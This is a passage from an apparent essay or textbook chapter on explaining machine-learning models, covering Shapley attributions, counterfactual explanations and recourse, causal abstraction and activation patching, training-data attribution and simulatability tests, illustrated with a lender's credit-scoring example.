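Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this the basis of SHAP, a widely used method. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with certain desirable properties. One is that the values add up exactly to the gap between the output and the baseline. Another is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, whatever the other features are, that feature's value never falls. LIME with its usual settings guarantees neither property.

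In a linear model the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is the feature's weight multiplied by the gap between Ana's figure and the reference figure.

| Reference applicant | Income | Savings | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0), who scores 55 | 10 × (3 − 4) = −10 | 5 × (2 − 3) = −5 | −20 × (1 − 0) = −20 | −35 |
| Ben (3, 2, 0), who scores 40 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

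The reference therefore acts as an unstated foil. The first row explains why Ana scored 20 rather than 55, and the second why she scored 20 rather than Ben's 40. If the lender compared her with someone who earned £80,000 but was otherwise like Ben, her income would get an attribution of −50 and look like the main problem. SHAP normally compares a case with an average over many others, which is close to Miller's suggestion of using the normal case as the foil. But Ana can't interpret the numbers unless the lender tells her what the reference is.

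The values also depend on whether we explain the score or the decision. Suppose we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and use the first reference applicant again. Switching the missed payment turns an approval into a refusal whatever we have switched before it, while switching income or savings never changes the decision, so the missed payment gets −1 and the other two get 0. Yet the lender would have approved Ana if she had earned £50,000, which is why her income counted as an actual cause of the refusal. Income's zero means only that the difference between £40,000 and £30,000 never changed the decision.

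### Whether inputs change alone or together

SHAP must assign values to the features it has not yet switched. It can average over all applicants, which amounts to setting the switched features to Ana's values by intervention and letting the others vary as they usually do. This gives interventional Shapley values. It can also average only over applicants who share Ana's values for the switched features, which gives conditional Shapley values.

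Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional average. Because this is difficult to calculate, they approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional average. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that SHAP should be defined by the interventional average instead. They worried that other researchers would try to improve SHAP by calculating the conditional average more accurately.

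In their main example, the lender's files also record late fees, which the formula ignores. Half of all applicants have missed one payment and paid a fee, and the other half have done neither. Neither fact is related to income or savings. Ana's missed payment puts her score 10 points below what it would be with an average payment record. The interventional method gives −10 to the missed payment and 0 to the fee. The conditional method gives −5 to each, because knowing that she paid a fee is enough to know that she missed a payment. But deleting the fee from her file would not change her score.

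There is also a case for the conditional method. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the view that a feature can have an indirect influence through the information it carries, even if the model doesn't use that feature. For example, an auditor might want to know whether the lender's scores reveal applicants' ethnicity through their postcodes. The paper finds serious problems with both methods. The conditional method needs another model of how the features are related, while the interventional method runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur.

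A third method uses knowledge of what causes what. Suppose applicants' savings always follow their income according to S = I − 1, which differs from the link assumed earlier, so each extra £10,000 of income brings another £1,000 of savings. Ana fits this rule, since 3 − 1 = 2. If the average applicant earns £40,000 and has £3,000 saved, Ana's income and savings together lower her score by 15 points. If missed payments are unrelated to income and savings, the three methods divide those points as follows.

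| Method | Income | Savings | What happens to the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −10 | −5 | It stays as it was |
| Conditional | −7.5 | −7.5 | Learning one reveals the other |
| Causal | −12.5 | −2.5 | Changing income changes savings, but not the reverse |

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposed the method in the last row. If we switch income first, savings fall with it and income gets all 15 points. If we switch savings first, savings get 5 points and income gets the remaining 10. The method averages the two orders to get the values in the table. It also separates income's direct contribution, here 10 points, from the 2.5 that come through savings.

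Each of the three rows correctly answers a different question. The first describes how the formula used Ana's figures, the second what we can infer about her score from those figures, and the third how her income mattered once we count its effect on her savings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice between interventional and conditional values is often the most consequential one in this kind of attribution, and recommends that every paper name the version it uses.

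### Finding the smallest change that would alter a decision

Ana can't learn from attributions what would have got her the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to give people that information without requiring companies to reveal how their models work. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000. Under our lender's formula, Ana would have needed to earn £50,000.

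For larger models, a computer can search for the nearest input x′ that gives the desired output y′. It keeps the model fixed and looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the actual input x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical variation, measured as the median distance from its median, and adding up the results. This distance favours explanations that change only a few features.

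They tested the search on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam scores and race. For one Black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, they asked what would have to differ for the network to predict an average result. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and being white. With the distance they recommend, it was an exam score of 33.5 and being white, with no change in grades. For another student, the ordinary distance gave a grade average below zero.

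Both answers showed that the network treated this student differently because of race. But the researchers warn that a counterfactual that leaves out race does not show that race was irrelevant. The same network assessed white students, yet the changes the search recommended for them did not involve race.

Ana's nearest counterfactual also depends on how distance is measured. If income typically varies by £10,000 and savings by £1,000, the £20,000 pay rise is a distance of 2 and the extra £4,000 of savings a distance of 4, so the pay rise is nearer. If savings typically vary by £4,000, saving more is the nearer change. The formula fails for the missed payment if more than half of all applicants have missed none, because the recommended measure of variation is then zero and the formula divides by it.

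Ana could also combine changes in endless ways. For example, an income of £40,000 with savings of £4,000 gives 40 + 20 − 20 = 40, which is enough. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, regard this as a basic difficulty, since any number of counterfactuals can explain the same decision and there must be some reason to prefer one over another. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested offering several, chosen partly by what the person can change. That helps Ana, but it also lets the lender decide which options she hears about.

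### Turning a counterfactual into advice

Algorithmic recourse is the problem of finding something a person can do to get a better decision from a model. A counterfactual that changes one feature and holds the rest fixed may be poor advice, because actions usually have side effects. In 2021 Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed looking for an intervention in the person's life, not just the nearest point in the data. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, repeats the argument with the example of an applicant who learns that more education would have got her the loan. Studying for a degree would also make her older and affect her future salary, and the model may use both.

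For Ana, we can compare the two approaches directly. If only her income changes, she needs £50,000, as before. If her savings follow her income by the rule S = I − 1, she needs

10I + 5(I − 1) − 20 = 40, so I = 4.33

An income of £43,333 would therefore be enough, because her savings would rise to £3,333. The figure of £50,000 is correct for the formula, but it is £6,667 more than she needs to earn. Side effects can also make such advice fail. If a job paying £50,000 required her to spend £1,000 of her savings on moving house, she would score 50 + 5 − 20 = 35 and the lender would refuse her again.

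The lower figure holds only if higher income causes higher savings. If people from wealthy families tend to have more of both, the lender's records could look the same, but a pay rise might not increase Ana's savings. Recourse therefore needs a causal model of the applicants' lives, which the lender's formula does not contain.

If a relative pays what Ana owes and the lender removes the missed payment from her file, her score rises to 40 and she gets the loan. The counterfactual "with no missed payments, you would have been approved" is therefore true of the model. But if the missed payment was only a sign of trouble such as a lost job, her risk of default has not changed.

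*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods by default explain the model, not the world, although companies commonly market them for real-world decisions. It warns that a method can correctly identify a cause within a model but wrongly suggest that the same factor is a cause in the world.

### What attributions fail to reveal

Even someone interested only in the model can misread an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules for clinical trials had no effect on the estimated survival benefit for patients. Cara's case helps to show why that conclusion doesn't follow.

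Cara has a missed payment and a low income, and the second lender refuses anyone with either problem. Suppose a third lender refuses only people with both. To explain each refusal, we can start with an applicant who has neither problem and add Cara's problems one at a time, again counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. With the second lender, the problem we add first gets −1 and the other gets 0. With the third, the first gets 0 and the other gets −1. Averaged over the two orders, each problem gets −½ with both lenders. Yet fixing one problem would get Cara a loan only from the third lender, and she can't tell from the attributions which kind of lender she is dealing with.

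Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result for methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives values that add up to the gap between the output and the baseline average. A linear method gives each feature a value that depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of single-feature functions. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along the path from a reference input to the case being explained.

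Suppose a user wants to know whether increasing a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and sees only the attribution. Call "raise" the first hypothesis and "lower" the second. A decision rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem says that every rule satisfies

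specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule that relies on the attribution alone can guarantee a better result.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature. Completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the difference between the output and the baseline. If income is the only feature, an applicant scores 20 and the baseline is 55, then income's attribution is −35, whether a little more income would raise or lower the score. In a flexible model with many features, one can likewise give an attribution any value by changing how the model behaves far from the case, while leaving its behavior near the case unchanged.

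The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to be altered in this way, as most neural networks are, so it does not apply to Ana's score, which comes from a linear model. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its gap from the reference gives the feature's weight. But someone who saw only the comparison with Ben could still wrongly conclude from the 0 for income that income doesn't matter.

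Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether their worst-case result matters for the models people actually train, using neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing when used to judge which direction of change would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. On simple tables, LIME and methods based on the model's slope could do better, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn whether a higher income would help Ana, the lender can rerun the model with a higher income. This answers the question directly, though it becomes harder when many features may have to change together.

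*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. For Cara, this would mean giving −1 to her two problems jointly. That avoids dividing the score arbitrarily between them, but it doesn't tell her whether fixing one would be enough.

### What disagreement between methods means

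Without a record of the correct explanation, researchers may look for agreement between methods. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, defend agreement as a good criterion for trusting an explanation, but add that all the methods can agree and still be wrong. They therefore require each method first to give consistent results in relevantly similar cases. LIME and interventional SHAP risk sharing an error because both run the model on altered inputs. If those inputs are unrealistic, the model's odd responses to them could distort both explanations in the same way.

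Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. The interventional, conditional and causal methods gave Ana three different attributions, and all of them were correct. Zhong (2026) notes in *GFGE* that explanation techniques draw on different evidence and answer different questions. Mattioli and colleagues go further, arguing that comparisons between methods with very different assumptions may be meaningless. They sort the methods into philosophical schools based on their own reading of the original papers, so the labels are open to dispute. But their warning fits Ana's case, where agreement would be worth seeking only between methods that used the same reference applicant and made the same assumption about her savings.

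### Whether explaining a model requires a model of the world

Karimi goes further, arguing that explainable AI is "causality in disguise" and that its disputes persist because researchers have made so little effort to find the causal models that would settle them. He sorts requests for explanation into six questions, two about the data, two about how the model works and two about particular decisions. He defines an answer as accurate and complete if it matches what the true structural causal model implies.

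He then offers two theorems. The first is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, because we can use it to answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels. The second is that it is also necessary, since anyone with a different causal model will get at least one of the six wrong.

The second theorem establishes less than it seems to. It assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Since the true model defines the right answers, it follows almost immediately that any other model gets at least one question wrong. But that question need not be the one someone asked. The lender could be mistaken about why people miss payments and still explain correctly how its formula treats them.

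Karimi denies that his argument is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which forecasters try to approach but can rarely obtain. This comparison reasonably defends the theorems as a statement of the goal. He concedes that the goal is usually out of reach, because hidden common causes can mislead researchers and several causal diagrams may fit even unlimited observational data. He also accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases.

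The opposing view is that explaining what a model does requires no causal model of the world. Janzing and colleagues separate an applicant's real circumstances from the numbers entered into the program. Their method requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that these numbers cause the output. Anyone who can run the program can set the numbers, so hidden common causes are not a problem. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) similarly represents a classifier as a causal model with two levels, the inputs and the output. It assumes that the inputs do not affect one another, but notes that this may be false for tabular data such as the lender's.

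Counterfactuals can help people check their records for mistakes, which Wachter and colleagues give as a practical reason for leaving out causal relations in the world. If the lender wrongly recorded a missed payment for Ana, correcting the entry would change only that figure and raise her score to 40. A theory of how income affects savings would add nothing to this explanation.

Both sides treat explanations as causal, but they disagree mainly about which system needs a causal model. Karimi himself says that questions about a program's architecture need a causal model of the program, and that questions about bias in the program's environment need a causal model of the world. The lender already has what it needs to answer the first kind of question. A model of the world is necessary when Ana asks what she should do, or when the lender asks why borrowers default.

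Building such a model is demanding. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes one approach and acknowledges that it needs several extra components and more extensive data than the original model did. But the approach can estimate total effects. If savings follow income, for example, an extra £10,000 a year adds 15 points to Ana's score, although the formula's weight on income is only 10.

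But missing causal models can't be the whole reason for the disputes. Although we know exactly how the lender's formula works and have assumed a causal rule for Ana's savings (S = I − 1), someone still has to decide whom to compare her with, and whether to tell her about the £43,333 income or the missed payment. Those choices depend on what Ana wants to know and what she can change.

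## Explaining a model through its internal computation and its training

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can run it on the same input again, record every number it computes, change one of them and see how the output responds. Nobody can rerun the cotton panic of 1946 with a calmer speculator in New Orleans. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody can measure or alter the small parts of the weather, a brain or an economy so exactly. With a neural network, everything that happens between the input and the output, which is one part of the output's causal history in Lewis's sense, is therefore available in full.

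The full record of a model's computation is not much use to a person, though. A large language model may carry out billions of multiplications and additions to produce a single word. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as something of a paradox. A teacher can walk a class through the operations, but that won't show whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Karimi wants explanations to rest on true causal models, but also accepts that people cannot follow billions of low-level steps and need a simpler causal model that groups them.

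### Choosing a level of description

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. We can describe a network activation by activation, or describe only which outputs go with which inputs, as LIME and SHAP do. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, mostly works at a level in between. Researchers look for a short algorithm that describes how the network gets from input to output. Geiger and colleagues compare this to the work of cognitive scientists, who describe thinking at a level between brain chemistry and observable behaviour.

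Schuster and Boge treat the choice of level as a trade-off, because the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, and every simplification leaves something out. They adopt a formula from Søgaard, who proposes choosing the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

w₁ × (discrepancy between the explanation and the model) + w₂ × (size of the explanation)

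The formula doesn't set the weights. An engineer looking for a fault needs a small discrepancy and can accept a long explanation, while someone deciding whether to trust one prediction usually needs a short one.

Measuring the discrepancy is harder. Many algorithms add three numbers and give the same answers, so comparing outputs can't show which one a network uses.

### Swapping activations between two runs

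Activation patching is a way to test a claim about what happens inside a network. Researchers run the network on one input, called the source, and save the activations at some location. Then they run it on another input, called the base, but replace the activations at that location with the saved ones and compute the later layers from there. When researchers use this swap to test a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, they call it an interchange intervention.

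Suppose a network correctly adds any three numbers a, b and c, and we suspect that it adds a and b first. We can write the hypothesis as a structural causal model:

s := a + b
output := s + c

For the base input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), s is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the hypothesis on the base input but set s to 9, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. We then choose a location in the network that we think represents s, copy the activations there from the source run into the base run, and see whether the network also outputs 12.

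Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this comparison. Let L be the network, H the hypothesis, i an intervention on L, and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on H. Let τ be a map that translates the network's activations into values of the variables in H. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention in the range being tested,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

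In the example, i overwrites the activations, ω(i) sets s to 9, and both sides should output 12. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that such agreement is not enough to locate s in the network. To locate it, researchers use a stricter version called constructive abstraction, which assigns each variable in the hypothesis a separate group of neurons.

A single match is weak evidence, especially with these inputs, because the network would also output 12 if the location carried a + c or b + c. Stanford AI Lab's version of the example uses a different base input, which distinguishes the three possibilities.

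| What the copied activations carry | Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| a + c | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 11 + 1 = 12 | 11 + 1 = 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the hypothesis give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the hypothesis abstracts the network exactly if this accuracy is 100 per cent, and approximately if it is lower. The accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. If the output were the lender's decision and not a sum, most swaps between two applicants with low scores would still produce a refusal, so a poor hypothesis could look accurate.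 *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore concentrates on pairs for which the swap changes the output.

A perfect score shows that the effect of a and b on the output passes through this location, but not that the network has already added them there. The location might hold a and b separately, with a later layer adding all three numbers at once. Copying the location from the source would still replace both a and b, so the output would match the hypothesis for every pair. To check for this, we could try to replace a while leaving b alone. If that works, a and b are still separate there.

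### When no single neuron carries the variable

The intermediate sum, s, may not be stored in any single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations h₁ = s + 2c and h₂ = 2s − c, and the network's output is (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which equals s + c. In the base run, s = 3 and c = 3, so the activations are 9 and 3. In the source run, s = 9 and c = 6, so they are 21 and 12. Changing only s in the base run to its source value should give 9 + 3 = 12, but copying only the first neuron's activation from the source run gives 13.2, and copying only the second's gives 7.8.

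But (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 equals s, and (2h₁ − h₂)/5 equals c. If we set the first combination to 9 and keep the second at 3, both activations become 15 and the output is (45 + 15)/5 = 12. Describing the layer with combinations like these instead of individual neurons amounts to rotating its axes. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically by adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs the hypothesis implies.

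*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to say whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs contained matching objects or neither did. Researchers suspected that the network judged each pair and then compared the two judgements. They couldn't find those judgements in separate groups of neurons, and found them only after rotating the activations.

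Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the same method to the addition example in a real model. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to the fourth layer, they could replace each number separately, so the model had not yet combined them. By the eleventh layer, only the total remained. Between those layers, the most accurate of the three partial-sum hypotheses was that the model adds the first two numbers first, but it was only partly right. The hypothesis that a location carries everything needed for the total matched at every layer, even where the model had not yet added anything. This is the same problem that arose with separate values of a and b, and the researchers treat the hypothesis as trivial.

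Pîslar and colleagues propose describing the middle layers with a combination of algorithms, each applying to some inputs. They leave an input without an algorithm if none fits it well enough. This makes the trade-off between levels measurable, because requiring higher accuracy reduces the number of inputs the explanation covers.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Mechanistic explanations are usually presented as if a network's behavior had only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler logical steps in different ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for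 "only the first" and "only the second".

Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour when they remove the rest. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that did this perfectly. On average, they found about 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps, or more than 45,000 readings in total. Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms this way and found 159 ways to match them to the activations with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

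The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers but did not solve the problem.

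These counts need care because removing the rest of a network shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the intact network depends on it. If either of two circuits in a network would be enough, the case resembles Cara's refusal, where the missed payment and the low income were each sufficient. Both circuits may then belong in the explanation, and it would be a mistake to present one as the whole explanation. Different logical readings of a single circuit are harder to reconcile, because they assign different steps to the same neurons.

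The networks were also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. Other studies suggest that the problem persists in larger models but is not always serious. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that varying the inputs used for the search produced circuits with different parts that did the same job. An engineer could probably use any of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. This is more worrying for a company that has to file one explanation with a regulator. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families,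 and found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### When almost any algorithm fits

The map τ that translates activations into the hypothesis's variables can be a rotation or something much more complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, if we allow any map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The others are that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

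The rough reason is that if the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover a, b and c from them, compute what any given algorithm would output after the swap, and find new activations that make the network produce that output. The swap then succeeds because of what the map computes, so we learn little about the network from it.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their task, a language model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". With flexible maps, an algorithm for this task matched Pythia models perfectly even before training, when their parameters were random and they couldn't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gets the answers right. With maps limited to rotations, the match in a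 model with 410 million parameters became nearly perfect only as the model learned the task.

A perfect score with a flexible map is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm being tested. Restricting the maps helps, but it assumes that a rotation can separate the information a network stores, which is known to be false for some small networks. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since a strict map may miss an algorithm that the network uses and a flexible one may give a false positive.

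Restricted maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link features that have no causal connection in the model, and that together these features behave like the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the map made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The real variable may still exist elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a form that researchers cannot find with that map.

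### What makes a mechanistic explanation good

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the broad definition. If a map lets us control the network exactly as an algorithm implies, they will say that the network implements the algorithm, however strange the map is. But they don't think every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should help us predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, because that is usually what we want to know, rather than how it handles a fixed list of inputs.

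They give the example of a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If she does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or applied only to a narrower skill. In 2025, Huang and colleagues applied this idea to language models and found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict whether it would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

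This is close to Watts's request that sociologists test an explanation on cases they did not use to build it. Such a test also excludes some of the false matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the match largely disappeared, apparently because the map had memorised the names. Geiger, Harding and Icard also stress how hard such maps are to learn, but Sutter and colleagues found this for only one of the three algorithms they tried on the task with pairs of objects. Parasite features may be harder to exclude by testing on new sentences, because a map that links two unrelated features could still work on those sentences.

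Prediction also affects how exact an explanation should be. Suppose our adding network is always right except that it treats 7 + 8 as 16. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly. The simpler statement that the network adds a and b first would match it slightly less well, but it would let us call the answer to 7 + 8 a mistake, and it might better help us predict what further training would correct. For reasons like these, Geiger, Harding and Icard think a less accurate abstraction can sometimes explain more.

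Méloux and colleagues consider a more relaxed reply, that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. They mention a debate in which Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can activate pathways that normally lie dormant, and Wu and colleagues answered that explanations found this way still support prediction and control. That answer may be enough for someone who wants control. An engineer who wants to stop a model from producing insults can use any intervention that works and has no bad side effects. But an auditor who asks whether the lender's model infers ethnicity from postcodes can't accept both an explanation that includes this step and one that doesn't. A dormant pathway is also a poor answer to Ana, who wants to know what produced her refusal, not what could have changed it.

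Méloux and colleagues argue that we can't choose between the candidate explanations by simplicity alone, since it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it had one more neuron. They suggest stricter tests that also check whether the parts left out of an explanation make no difference. For now, the most convincing explanation uses a simple map, passes swap tests on new kinds of input, and survives reasonable changes in the analysis.

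### Following the history back to training

If the lender fitted its formula to past repayment records, those records are also part of the causal history of its decision to refuse Ana. Training-data attribution aims to measure how much each training example affected a model's output. This usually means estimating how the output would have differed if the model had been trained without that example. Retraining the model without the example would show the difference directly, but repeating this for each of millions of examples is infeasible for a large model.

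Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining. Suppose training has chosen the parameters θ that minimise the average error over n examples. Removing an example z reduces its weight in that average from 1/n to zero, and the best parameters shift by about

(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the slope of the error on z, or how that error changes as each parameter changes. H is the curvature of the average error, or how quickly it rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If it rises steeply, removing one example can't move the parameters far. To estimate the effect on a particular output, we multiply the shift in the parameters by the slope of that output.

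We can check the estimate on a very simple model, in which the lender sets the weight on missed payments by averaging the figures suggested by five past borrowers' records. The figures are −10, −10, −15, −15 and −50, so the weight is −20. If the error on each record is ½(y − θ)², where y is the borrower's figure and θ is the weight, the slope for the last borrower is −20 − (−50) = 30 and the curvature is 1. The estimated shift from removing that borrower is 30/5 = 6, which gives a weight of −14. Recalculating the average without the borrower gives −12.5. Ana would have scored 27.5 rather than the estimated 26, and the lender would have refused her either way. In this model the estimated shift is always too small by a fraction 1/n, where n is the number of borrowers, so the gap would hardly matter with 500 borrowers.

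The method suits neural networks less well because H is far too large to calculate exactly, training often stops before the average error reaches a minimum, and two runs on the same data can end with different parameters. Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing single images and retraining. The estimates closely matched the results for a simple classifier and had a correlation of 0.86 with them for a small neural network. In 2021 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were often wrong for deeper networks. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the estimates were closer to the effect of reducing an example's weight while keeping the network near its trained state than to the effect of retraining from the start.

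In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how training texts influenced the outputs of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential texts tended to share ideas with the output, while in smaller ones they often shared only words. This is useful evidence about what models learn from their data, but the researchers checked their approximations only on smaller models and against the narrower question that Bae and colleagues had identified. The results don't show how a model with 52 billion parameters would have answered if it had been trained without those texts.

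Researchers now often judge these methods by removing random groups of training examples, retraining the model, and measuring how well the estimates rank the results. In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reported that existing estimates for large neural networks often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method, MAGIC, traces the effect of each example's weight through every step of training, and they found it nearly as accurate as such a method could be. But MAGIC has to repeat much of this work for each output it explains, and it needs the training data and a reproducible training run, which people outside the company that built a model seldom have.

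Even a perfect estimate of each training example's influence can miss a cause. If two documents state the same fact and either is enough for a model to learn it, removing only one changes nothing, so each has no influence on its own. This is the same problem as in Cara's case, and one has to remove both documents to see that they mattered.

### Why it answered and why it works that way

The questions "Why did the model give this answer?" and "Why did training produce a model that answers this way?" concern different parts of one causal history. Activation patching helps with the first question because it changes what happens during a single run while keeping the trained network fixed. To answer the second, we have to compare the network with others that training could have produced instead.

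Two networks could have the same internal computation for different reasons. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to train a network to follow a chosen algorithm. The trainers perform swaps during training and correct the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's. Suppose one adding network learned to compute a + b first because its trainers used this method, while another learned to do so from ordinary sums alone. Patching could give identical results for both. To tell them apart, we would need the training records or would have to train the network again without the swaps.

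Evidence about training is just as limited when the question is about the network's computation. Suppose removing some training examples would make a network more likely to get 1 + 8 + 3 wrong. The network may have memorised the answer from those examples, or they may have helped it learn to add. Influence estimates alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but patching and tests on unfamiliar sums might. Copies of the network saved during training can connect the two kinds of evidence by showing when an algorithm appears. According to work cited by Geiger, Harding and Icard, some small networks gradually switch from memorised answers to a general method at about the time they begin to handle new cases.

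Training examples also explain only part of why a system works as it does. Pîslar and colleagues think GPT-2 tended to add the first two numbers first because of its design. When it processes the second number, it can use the first but not the third. Neither swaps inside the trained model nor removing examples from its training data can confirm this. One would have to train a similar model that can use both earlier and later text, and check whether the tendency disappears.

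## Testing an explanation by what people can predict and do with it

Watts's test for sociologists, whether an explanation helps predict new cases, also works for explanations of a model. It is much easier to run on a model, because anyone with access can get the output for a new case at once. Someone who understands why the lender's formula refused Ana should be able to predict its output for other applicants.

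A model is simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests of this in 2017. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict what the model would do if the input were different.

### How to run the test

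Suppose the lender wants to know whether its explanations help people understand its model. It could divide volunteers into two groups at random and proceed as follows:

1. Both groups study the figures and decisions for the same 16 past applicants. One group also reads an explanation of each decision.
2. The researchers take this material away.
3. Both groups predict the model's decisions for 32 new applicants, with no explanations to help them.
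4. The researchers compare how often each group was right.

If the group with explanations gets 75 per cent right and the group with only the examples gets 65 per cent, the explanations seem to have added ten percentage points. Without the second group, we couldn't tell how much people had learned from the examples alone.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set three requirements for this kind of test. The new applicants must not come with explanations, because an explanation often reveals the model's output, as when LIME displays its own estimate of it. The model should also get half of the test cases wrong. Otherwise, a volunteer who is good at judging who will repay could predict an accurate model's outputs without understanding the model. Finally, volunteers must answer every question, or a rule that covers only a few easy cases would look better than it is.

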